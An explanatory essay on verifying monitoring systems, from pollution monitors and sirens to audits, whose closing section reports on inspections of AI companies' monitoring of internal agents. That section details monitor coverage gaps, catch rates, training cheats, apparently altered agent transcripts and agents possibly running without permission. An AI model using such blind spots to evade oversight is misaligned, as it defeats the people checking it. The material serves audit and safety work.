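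State and local agencies have a motive not to record air pollution on bad days. They run the monitors that determine whether a county meets federal air standards, and a county that fails faces expensive controls on its factories. Many of them also forecast pollution, so they know when a bad day is coming. Each monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a three-month quarter, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average.

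Suppose the limit for average fine-particle pollution is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county has 80 days at 13 and 10 days at 35. Its true average is 15.4, which is over the limit. If the monitor is off for five of the days at 35, the recorded average is 14.3 and the county passes, even though the monitor ran on 94% of days.

Mu and colleagues compared each monitor's gaps with the dates of local pollution alerts, which agencies issue when they expect bad air. Jersey City had 21 separate alerts between 2007 and 2014. Its monitor delivered a reading 88% of the time on ordinary days. That rate fell by about 10 percentage points during the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points, to about 60%, on the alert day and the day before.

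To see whether chance could produce such a pattern, the researchers assigned the 21 alerts to random dates, recalculated the weekly drop, and repeated this 5,000 times. A drop as large as the real one appeared in 1.4% of the trials.

They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. The average monitor showed no sign of gaming, but 11.7%, or about 159, had a pattern that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would put about 68 monitors in that group, so it probably includes many monitors that were gamed and many that were not. Most of the excess came from monitors that missed more data around alerts rather than less, as the theory predicts. The flagged monitors were concentrated in certain places. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, compared with about four expected by chance.

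EPA officials who heard the findings suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for the bad air. This could explain a gap a few days before an alert, but it does not easily explain one on the alert day itself. Mu and colleagues also considered the weather, but models that used weather data to predict missing readings did no better than always guessing that the reading would be there. The monitors probably weren't overwhelmed by dirty air either, since approved instruments for fine particles can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic meter and over 99% of daily readings were below 100.

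The strongest evidence for a motive is that monitors in counties already violating the standards were considerably more likely to be flagged, but the study can't show why any particular monitor was off. A monitor that misses bad days makes the air look cleaner than it was, even if it was off for an innocent reason such as a filter change.

An outsider can apply this method wherever there is a log of when each sensor was off and an independent list of the days when trouble was expected. Storm forecasts and pollution alerts are often public, but sensor logs often aren't. An annual uptime average can't replace a log because it doesn't show when the sensor was off.

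### Siren tests

Because sirens are silent almost all the time, operators have to test them. For years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned the tests of sirens around nuclear power plants into a reliability score covering the previous four quarters:

Siren reliability = successful siren tests / all siren tests × 100%

A plant with a score of 94% or more was "green", the normal condition. Below 94% it was "white", which could bring extra inspections, and below 90% it was "yellow", a more serious finding.

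A plant that tests 100 sirens every month runs 1,200 tests a year. If 60 fail, it scores 95% and is rated green. Those failures could be scattered across all the sirens, with each one soon repaired, or they could all come from five sirens that failed every test, which left the people living near them without a working siren all year.

The score also treats sirens as if they failed one at a time. In June 2026, as Tropical Storm Arthur approached, emergency managers in Cherokee County, Georgia, warned residents that none of the county's 58 outdoor sirens was working, WSB-TV reported. One siren in Woodstock had become stuck in transmit mode, and its signal blocked the signals to all the others, according to a later WSB-TV report (2026). The county took that siren offline, restarted the system and got the other 57 working again.

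The nuclear score does not cover Cherokee County's sirens, but it would have made the outage look mild. If the county tested all 58 sirens monthly, and in one year they all failed one test because of such an outage but passed every other test, the county would score 638 out of 696, or 92%. If the outage began and ended between two tests, the county would score 100%.

The interval between tests also affects how long a fault goes unnoticed. A siren that breaks the day after a monthly test stays broken for a month, and on average a fault goes unnoticed for about half the interval. Availability calculations should include this time as well as repair time. If a siren runs for 600 days between failures and takes two days to repair, its availability is 99.7% when only repair time is counted. Including the time before the fault is found lowers that to about 97% with monthly tests and about 77% with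 yearly tests.

An operator who knows the date of a test can prepare for it. The NRC's *Alert and Notification System Evaluation* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow, warns against "preconditioning", which means testing the sirens and fixing any faults just before the official test. The official test then measures sirens in better condition than they would be in during an emergency. The procedure allows repairs that happen to fall before a test. It also directs inspectors to check that a test activates everything the siren needs, from every place that can trigger it. For example, a siren designed to work without mains power should not pass just because mains power was available.

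The operators calculated their own scores, and inspectors checked the data. At one plant, the NRC found discrepancies in the siren data and itself rated the indicator white until the operator could report accurately.

The score has since been dropped, which makes sense because many places now rely mainly on phone, radio and television alerts, and a plant that stops using sirens as its main warning has no siren tests to report. In January 2023, *Recommendation for Approval to Retire the Reactor Oversight Process Performance Indicator* (Dorman, 2023) proposed replacing the score with a measure of how well plants maintain their emergency facilities and equipment. The inspection procedure dropped the score in December 2024. Inspectors now spend four to five hours every two years on a system with sirens, and two to three hours on one without. The phone alerts may well reach more people, but outsiders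 have lost a simple number that showed how often the warning equipment around each plant passed its tests.

### National alert tests

Since the Cold War, the United States has had a system for the president to address the whole country in an emergency, but no president has ever used it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends the message to a few dozen radio stations, other broadcasters pick it up from those stations and repeat it, and more broadcasters relay it from them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the reliability of this national relay was questionable, partly because of gaps in coverage, a lack of backup routes and a lack of testing. Local stations had used the same equipment for storm warnings for years, but nobody had tested the whole chain from FEMA to the public.

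FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, held the first nationwide test on 9 November 2011. Of the broadcasters and cable companies that reported their results, about 82% had received the message. Some of these got poor sound, and some could not pass the message on. Years of local use had not revealed these faults.

By 2016, about 95% of those reporting received the message, and 86% passed it on. The share that received it fell to 89% in 2021, then rose above 95% in 2023. The fall in 2021 does not necessarily mean that the system had got worse, because the agencies sent the 2016 message over the internet but in 2021 used only the older chain of broadcasters, to see how the system would cope without the internet. The 2021 figure is therefore more relevant to an attack or disaster that takes the internet down.

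These rates leave out stations that didn't report. If 80 of 100 stations file a report and 95% of those received the message, the total that received it could be anywhere from 76 to 96, depending on the 20 that didn't file. A station whose equipment has been broken for months may be less likely to file.

The test message also differs from a real one. In 2011 the agencies tested with the code used for a real presidential alert, but since 2016 they have used a separate test code and a short recorded message. A real alert can last as long as the president keeps talking. Equipment that handles two minutes of test audio will probably handle a real alert too, but the later tests did not confirm this.

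Thousands of stations take part in each test, so the agencies can estimate quite precisely how often a single station fails. They know much less about faults that would stop the whole system, because there had been only seven national tests by 2023. Even seven tests without such a fault would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 35% chance of a national failure on any given day would pass all seven about one time in 20.

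Germany's first nationwide warning day since reunification, held on 10 September 2020, failed. The federal civil-protection agency had announced alerts for 11 a.m., but many people received the alert on the agency's phone app about half an hour late. Local control centres had overloaded the system by sending their own alerts through it at the same time as the national one. Many towns had no sirens because they had taken them down after the Cold War. The interior ministry called the test a failure, and the head of the agency lost his job.

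A failure like this is much stronger evidence than a success would have been. The agency had chosen the date and had months to prepare, so it could hardly have expected to do better in a sudden emergency. A success would have shown only that the alerts could get through on a day when everyone involved was ready. A test whose date the operators didn't know would more closely resemble a real emergency.

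Germany cancelled the 2021 warning day and held the next one in December 2022. By then it had added cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone in an area without an app. In the agency's evaluation, about nine in ten people received at least one warning, but only about half received one by cell broadcast. Germany has since held warning days in September, and the agency reported that more people received the cell broadcast message in 2023.

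On a warning day, officials set the time of the alert in advance, and nobody has to decide whether the danger is real. In July 2021, between the first two German tests, floods killed more than 130 people in the Ahr valley. The district did not call for an evacuation along the river until shortly after 11 p.m., hours after the water had reached villages upstream.

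## Audits and inspections

Most operators keep their own logs and run their own tests, so an outsider who relies on these is trusting the operator to record its failures. Independent auditors can read unpublished internal records, and they often visit the site to inspect the equipment and watch staff work. How much they find depends heavily on which records they can see and who pays them.

### How an auditor checks a control

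An auditor begins by turning the operator's claim about a control, meaning any step the operator relies on to catch or stop a problem, into a statement that evidence could contradict. If a company announces that it promptly reviews serious alerts, the auditor needs to establish which alerts count as serious and how quick is prompt. The testable statement might be that between 1 January and 30 June, a trained reviewer opened each of the monitor's "high"-rated alerts within 30 minutes, and either wrote down a reason for closing it or passed it to the duty manager.

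The auditor then defines the population, which is every event the statement applies to, in this case all the high-rated alerts from those six months. A careful auditor takes these from the monitor's own log and compares them with the company's list of review tickets. The list alone isn't enough because it omits alerts that never became tickets, and those are the ones nobody reviewed. If the log contains 1,460 high-rated alerts and there are only 1,400 tickets, the auditor has found a problem before examining any individual alert.

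Few auditors have time to check 1,460 alerts, so they draw a sample. They should choose it at random and not let the company pick, since the company would naturally offer its tidiest cases. They then gather evidence in four ways:

- Enquiry means asking staff how they handle alerts. It is quick, but people tend to describe the procedure as it should be, so auditors don't rely on it alone.
- Observation means watching a reviewer work through live alerts. It shows what staff do when an auditor is in the room.
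- Inspection of records means reading tickets, call logs and system logs to see what happened on days when no auditor was there.
- Re-performance means doing the work again independently. The auditor might read an old alert without seeing the reviewer's decision, reach a verdict and compare the two.

Of these, only re-performance can directly reveal a bad decision that was perfectly documented. A reviewer may have opened an alert within four minutes and recorded a clear reason for closing it, but the reason may have been wrong.

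### Design and operating effectiveness

Technology companies often show customers that their controls work by commissioning a SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant writes under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether staff carried out the controls over a period, usually three to twelve months.

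A company that wrote its alert procedure on 29 June could receive a clean SOC 2 Type 1 report dated 30 June, even if nobody had yet followed the procedure. A Type 2 report for January to June would require evidence from all six months. Customers who see only "SOC 2" on a company's website can't tell which type of report the company received.

To test the alert control for a Type 2 report, the auditor might draw 60 alerts from the monitor's log and trace each from flag to resolution. For example, the monitor's log records a flag at 02:14 on 9 March, and the ticket system shows that a reviewer opened it at 02:31. The reviewer noted that an account was copying files it had no reason to access. The phone log shows a call to the duty manager at 02:50, and the server log shows the account losing access at 03:06. This alert passes because the records trace it to resolution, and they come from four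 separate systems, so one person could not easily have invented the whole sequence afterwards.

Suppose 54 of the 60 sampled alerts passed, three were opened late, two never became tickets, and a reviewer closed one without giving a reason. The auditor reports six exceptions, or 10%. With a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%, so staff may have mishandled between 55 and 300 of the 1,460 alerts.

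A sample with no exceptions could still miss a substantial failure rate. If staff mishandled 5% of all alerts, a random sample of 60 would contain no exceptions about one time in 20. A sample of 25, which is common, would miss an 11% failure rate about as often. Random samples are especially poor at finding rare but serious mistakes. If reviewers had wrongly dismissed three real attacks among the 1,460 alerts, a sample of 60 would have only about a 12% chance of including any of them. Auditors can reduce this risk by also selecting cases where the stakes were high.

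An auditor who samples alerts cannot find events the monitor failed to flag, because those events produced no alerts. The auditor also tests the control as the company described it. If the company had promised to open alerts within three days and had always done so, it would have received a clean report even though the control was far too slow to stop anyone.

### BioWatch

After questioning the national alert relay in 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited BioWatch, the air-sampling network that has never faced a large attack. The Department of Homeland Security ran about 600 air collectors in more than 30 cities at a cost of $87 million in 2015. Each collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A technician then takes the filter to a laboratory, where staff test it for the DNA of five dangerous agents, including anthrax. A result can take 36 hours.

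Department of Homeland Security officials told the auditors that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, defined as one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) concluded that the department had no reliable basis for this claim. In the 12 years BioWatch had been operating, the department had never worked out how sensitive each detector needed to be for the network to catch an attack of that size.

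Without such a requirement, even a good test result is hard to interpret. Suppose a detector reliably picks up 100 spores in a litre of air. Whether that is good enough depends on how many spores an attack with 10,000 casualties would send past the nearest collector, which in turn depends on the wind, the place of release and the distance between collectors.

The department pointed to four main sets of tests:

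| Tester | Part of the system | Substitute for the live agent | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Whole detector, from air intake to laboratory result | Killed versions of four of the five agents | No smoke, dust or other city pollution; no check for decay during 24 hours on the filter |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Washing the filter and extracting DNA | Killed versions of four of the five agents | Hard to extend to the whole detector |
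| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Catching particles and washing them off the filter | A bacterium that mimics anthrax, and synthetic particles | Only one of the five agents represented |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | DNA analysis | Purified or cloned DNA, or DNA from related organisms | No airborne particles |

Some of these gaps were unavoidable. The department could not release live anthrax in a city, and no sealed chamber was both large enough for the equipment and safe enough for the live agents. But killed bacteria may behave differently from live ones, and chamber air lacks many of the substances in city air, such as exhaust fumes, that can interfere with the analysis. Tests of separate parts also miss losses between them. If the filter keeps 80% of the particles, washing recovers 50% of those, and extraction gets DNA from 50% of the recovered particles,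 only 20% of the original material reaches the analysis, before any loss in transport.

The department could have tested BioWatch better within these constraints. In 2004 a National Research Council committee recommended outdoor tests with killed relatives of the real agents, which are safe to release. The department did hold an outdoor demonstration, and BioWatch detected the substitute. However, the testers did not systematically vary the amount in the air, so the result could not show the smallest amount the system can detect. They also had to use a different DNA test from the one BioWatch uses for the real agent.

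Officials used computer simulations to extrapolate from a single detector to a citywide network. One set, led by Sandia National Laboratories, modelled hypothetical networks with a range of sensitivities and optimally placed collectors. This was a reasonable way to compare designs, but the researchers drew no conclusions about the actual network. Another set, which helped to choose sites for the real collectors, used a 2004 sensitivity figure for an older version of the system and only one of the five agents.

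The siting studies also measured success in a way that could hide missed attacks. They used the "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. If one simulated attack infects 500,000 people and nine others infect 12,000 each, a network that detects only the largest protects 500,000 of 608,000 people, or 82%. But it misses nine attacks that are each above the 10,000-casualty line. The weighted figure is useful for deciding where to put a collector, since it favours places where a detector could help the most people, but it can't show that BioWatch detects catastrophic attacks in general.

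The size of release that would cause 10,000 casualties was also uncertain in these models, because researchers estimate the infectious dose of anthrax from experiments on other primates. If people are more vulnerable than the models assume, a smaller and less detectable release could cause that many casualties, and the simulations would overstate BioWatch's chance of detecting it.

### The department's reply

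The Department of Homeland Security accepted all the recommendations but disputed several of the underlying findings. It argued that its measure, the fraction of population protected, did link test results to attacks, and that its simulations used measured sensitivities. GAO replied that officials had declined to explain how any particular value of that fraction would show which attacks BioWatch could detect. Officials had also told GAO that no study combined the best test results with a simulation to determine this. GAO's argument was stronger because the department's letter contained no such study.

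Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, put the conclusion more bluntly in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*: "You can't claim it works." BioWatch might well detect a large anthrax attack, but the Department of Homeland Security could not show how likely that was.

Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch produced 149 positive results. There were no attacks in that period, so every alarm that reached a health official was false, even though the rate was only about one for every 18,000 filters, assuming all 600 collectors ran every day for those 12 years. Most of the false alarms came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarms threatened to disrupt the 2004 Super Bowl and the 2008 Democratic convention, and the authorities decided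 to disregard them, in some cases after hours of tense discussion.

Alexander Garza, then the department's chief medical officer, had defended the results at a congressional hearing in 2012, arguing that a positive result was only "a piece of data" showing that certain DNA was present, and that people had to decide what it meant (CIDRAP News, *BioWatch program faces GAO, congressional scrutiny*, 2012). That fairly describes the laboratory test, but a city needs to know whether to hand out antibiotics, and after years of harmless positives its officials would have good reason to doubt a real one.

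The department made BioWatch's test criteria stricter in 2011 and introduced new DNA tests by the end of 2012. BioWatch had no further positives through 2014, but the auditors did not check whether these changes had caused the decline. Stricter criteria can also make a test less sensitive, so an outsider who followed only the number of false alarms would have seen a clear improvement without knowing whether BioWatch had become worse at detecting the real agents.

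The audits seem to have affected spending on BioWatch more than knowledge about it. In 2012 GAO criticised plans for an automated version that would analyse samples on the spot in four to six hours. The auditors estimated that it would cost about $364 million a year to run, four times as much as the existing network, and found that officials had assumed early on that automation was the best solution. The department cancelled that version in 2014. It dropped a second upgrade in 2018 and a planned replacement in March 2024, after tests and other assessments showed that the technology was not ready. But GAO eventually closed its main recommendation, to establish what BioWatch can detect, as "not implemented".

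### EINSTEIN

The same department runs EINSTEIN, which watches internet traffic entering and leaving civilian federal agencies for signs of hacking. It had cost more than $1.2 billion by 2014. For GAO's *Information Security* (2016), auditors compared the system with the government's own technical guidance, reviewed its documents and interviewed staff. They also examined the warnings the department had sent to five agencies.

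EINSTEIN compares traffic with "signatures", which are known patterns of malicious data. This works for known attacks, but a new attack has no signature yet, so federal guidance recommends also using methods that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. EINSTEIN had only signatures, and it did not inspect some types of traffic at all.

The auditors then checked the signatures against 489 published security flaws in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office. Defense One's *US Homeland Security's $6B Firewall Has More Than a Few Frightening Blind Spots* (2016) reported that EINSTEIN could flag attacks on only 29 of them, or 6%, and some of those only partly. One reason was that the system did not sync with the standard national database of flaws.

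The share of attacks that EINSTEIN caught could differ from 6%, because hackers use some flaws constantly and others hardly ever. In principle, 29 well-chosen signatures could catch most attacks on those programs. Agencies also have other defences. But the department could not show that it had chosen the signatures well, because none of its performance measures covered how accurately the system detected intrusions.

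Coverage was also incomplete. All 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN's detection service had sent some traffic through its sensors, so an official could truthfully have said that every agency used EINSTEIN. But some agencies had not sent all their traffic, and only five of the 23 (22%) were receiving the newer service that blocks attacks.

The auditors checked warnings much as one would trace an alert from flag to resolution. They asked both the department and the agencies about the same notifications, and the two sides did not always agree on whether a warning had been sent or received. Checking only a log kept by the sender would have missed these disagreements. The auditors chose the five agencies partly by how many warnings each had received, not at random, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all 23. They do show that the final handover was unreliable in at least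 some cases.

The department accepted all nine recommendations. Unlike in the BioWatch audit, much of the disagreement here was about fairly simple facts, such as whether an email had arrived, which an auditor with access to both ends could settle.

### Canadian and Californian audits of public warnings

Scott Vaughan, then Canada's environment commissioner, told members of parliament that his team of federal auditors had checked whether the weather department had a system for verifying that its warnings were timely and accurate. The team knew of cases in which dangerous weather had arrived without a warning, but it did not list or classify them, according to his answer on openparliament.ca, which publishes parliamentary proceedings.

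Auditing whether a weather department verifies its own warnings is a sensible use of a small team's time. Counting missed storms across Canada would take years of weather data, and the count would soon be out of date, while a department that verifies its warnings can keep finding its mistakes after the auditors leave. But residents want to know how well the warnings work, and such an audit doesn't measure that directly, since a department could have an excellent verification system that accurately shows it misses half of all tornadoes.

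In 2021 Canada's Auditor General examined the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, or GPHIN, which searches news and other public sources around the world for early signs of outbreaks. The auditors found that GPHIN had issued no alert about the virus that causes COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, however, its staff included links to articles about the Wuhan pneumonia cases in a daily report to Canadian officials. An alert would have gone to a wider group, including subscribers abroad. Since 2018, analysts had needed approval from senior managers to send one.

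The auditors had both the daily reports and the record of alerts, so they could distinguish a failure to detect the cases from a failure to escalate them. Someone who knew only that no alert went out might have recommended better news-search software, which would not have changed who had to approve an alert. It is unclear whether an alert would have made much difference, since ProMED had already posted news of the cases and the World Health Organization's China office knew of them by 31 December.

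California's State Auditor has reviewed the alerts that residents received during the Palisades and Eaton fires, which began in the Los Angeles area on 7 January 2025. CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* reports that the review, which is about 200 pages long, identified gaps in emergency notifications and recommended changes to the state's disaster response. The review came out more than a year after the fires started, so residents went through at least one more fire season without its findings.

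### Who pays the auditor

The auditors in these cases work for legislatures, so an agency that dislikes their findings can't replace them. A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own accountant. It may prefer one who asks few awkward questions, and accountants know this. It is hard to establish whether this arrangement corrupts audits, because an outsider usually sees only the auditor's version of the facts.

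*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study done with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. This was even though the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

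The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without notice to measure 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
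- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these re-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors beforehand. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. But honest auditors' readings should have been too low about as often as too high.

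The pollution readings that auditors reported under the old system were far too low. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the re-checks found that only 56% were.

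An outsider can look for the cluster just below the limit without any re-checks. If a company promises to answer alerts within 30 minutes and most of its recorded times fall between 27 and 30, somebody should ask why. The explanation may be innocent, since reviewers might work to the deadline, just as plants might clean up only enough to comply. In Gujarat, the re-checks ruled out the innocent explanation for the plants, because their real emissions showed no such cluster.

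Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot fully explain the drop. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the new system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

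Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because they released less into the water. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved, since it rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but issued a closure warning or had the plant's utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that those readings were real.

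Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus was introduced, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Random assignment and fixed pay remove an auditor's reason to please the plant, and re-checks make it risky to invent numbers out of laziness. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have taken the money without doing better work. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might in time have started to collude with the auditors.

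The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hires the auditor. Copying the full scheme would therefore require a whole industry to change how it buys audits, but a regulator could start with re-checks, which don't require changing who pays. Anyone reading an audit of a monitoring system can at least ask whether someone else re-measured any of the results.

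### What auditors cannot reach

A company that commissions a SOC 2 report describes the system that the accountant will examine, and it can draw the boundary where it likes. The accountant must state the boundary, but readers may not notice what lies outside it. An audit of OpenAI's 99.9% figure, for example, could have confirmed it without looking at the company's research workloads. Legislatures can set a wider scope than a company would choose, but their auditors also have to leave things out, as Vaughan's team did with missed storms.

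Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. GAO worked on its EINSTEIN audit from June 2014 to January 2016, and the department planned to add a way of blocking malicious web content later in 2016, so one of the main criticisms could have been out of date within months. The same is true of good results. A Type 2 report covering January to June may reach customers in August, and they may still be relying on it the following spring. Companies often cover the interval by writing a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not check it.

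Even auditors with strong legal powers sometimes can't examine records properly. Much of the work on where to place BioWatch collectors was in unpublished reports and spreadsheets, and GAO disclosed that it had reviewed only examples and otherwise relied on officials' descriptions. Relying on descriptions is a form of enquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. For EINSTEIN, the auditors gave Congress a restricted report in November 2015 and left some technical details out of the public version. Secrecy is reasonable when the details would help a hacker, but it means the public has to trust the auditor much as it would otherwise have to trust the operator.

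Sometimes the records an auditor needs do not exist. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms, logging was off too. An auditor who asked for every conversation the filters had blocked there would have received an empty list. To learn that the list was empty because the filters were off, the auditor would have had to send a test message through them or ask why such busy platforms had no blocked conversations.

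## Inspecting monitoring inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators of AI models work through an interface that lets them send a model questions and read its answers. This can teach them a lot about what the model can do, but not whether the company monitors the agents it uses for its own work. The monitor for those agents reads logs on the company's computers, and the model answers outsiders the same way whether the monitor is on or off. A published safety framework doesn't show whether the monitor is running either, because its text stays the same if someone turns the monitor off.

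Someone independent has to go inside an AI company to check its monitoring. The company could build a copy of the system for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matches the real system, which changes whenever the company gives its agents new tools or permissions. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a weakness at Anthropic that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

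### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both inspect monitoring from inside a company and still have very different grounds for confidence in their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit has established. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

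At AAL-1, which matches best practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, auditors would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

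OpenAI claimed, for example, that it monitored 99.9% of its coding agents' traffic. An AAL-1 auditor might check the calculation using OpenAI's figures. An AAL-2 auditor might ask for a list of every kind of work the company's agents do, and would then have a good chance of noticing the unmonitored research workloads. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the list was complete.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for developers of the most capable models generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two higher levels not yet feasible, so no audit available today can rule out a determined effort to deceive the auditor. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, which may happen within days. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments,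 including METR, and would benefit from more demand. But the paper rates even the best of these organisations' current work at the lowest level.

### What an evaluator would ask to see

For embedded assessments of agent monitoring, Charnock and colleagues propose three targets:

| Target | Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the agents' consequential activity do monitors read? | The live monitoring system; figures for monitored and exempt activity; the rules that assign activity to stronger monitors, weaker ones or none; sample transcripts |
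| Accuracy | Do monitors flag harmful behaviour and ignore harmless behaviour? | The live monitors and their settings; a sample of flagged transcripts; the company's own tests of detection and false alarms |
| Escalation and review | Do flags reach the right people in time to prevent harm? | The escalation rules; the queue of flags and how long each waited; the number each filter discarded; logs of past incidents |

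The coverage figure depends on which activity the evaluator counts. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, examined OpenAI's monitoring as of and before 21 July 2026. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful qualified for monitoring. The March figure of 99.9% could still be right for coding agents, but coverage probably missed 6% to 25% of the traffic from all agents on these models.

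An evaluator also needs the rules that determine which monitor checks which activity. The most capable monitors are expensive to run, so companies often apply cheaper ones widely and reserve the better ones for activity they consider risky. A company could therefore monitor all activity and still use its weakest monitor on the most dangerous work.

A monitor's accuracy depends on what it can read. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. But this works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error let the content of a model's reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so an evaluator should ask how the model was trained as well as how the monitor works.

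Detection rates should also come with a list of the cases used to measure them. Anthropic's training monitors reliably caught about 90% of a set of known ways to cheat on training tasks, but the rate for undiscovered ones could be lower. An evaluator with access to the live system can add new cases.

Escalation is the least tested of the three targets. Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes updates the filters between its monitors and its reviewers without checking whether they now discard more true cases. An evaluator could read a random sample of discarded flags. If all 300 flags in a sample were harmless, the evaluator could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of discarded flags were serious. But Anthropic's monitors raise roughly 100,000 flags a week, and 1% of that would still be about 1,000 serious cases a week.

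Documents and systems reveal only part of how monitoring works, so Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to interview staff and attend meetings. An engineer may know that nobody reads a certain queue at weekends, which no document would mention. But staff may speak more carefully when an evaluator is present, or move a sensitive discussion elsewhere.

### The assessments of 2026

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems at Anthropic, and published an account of it on 26 March 2026. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. One METR employee spent three weeks testing "a subset" of the company's monitoring and security systems, in METR's words. The assessment addressed most of the questions about coverage and accuracy, but METR's public account does not mention any test of escalation and review.

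METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked under escort on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found gaps in the monitoring at both companies. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

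The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was separate and examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

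Three people had six days to review roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was far too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing afterwards that the agents' work "often" missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

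The records were also missing about 10% of the agents' activity, by the investigators' estimate, because some computing environments had been reset and some runs had ended early. If runs tended to end early when something had gone wrong, the missing activity would include a disproportionate share of the problems. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, or about 90, the investigators found signs that the recorded commands and results had been altered and did not match what the agent had done.

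An evaluator who gets a transcript from a company should ask how much of the activity it covers and whether a separate record confirms the transcript. For example, a network log could show that a computer contacted an outside server even if the transcript does not. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to such infrastructure data, so they had to allow for errors they could not always correct.

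### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to stop.

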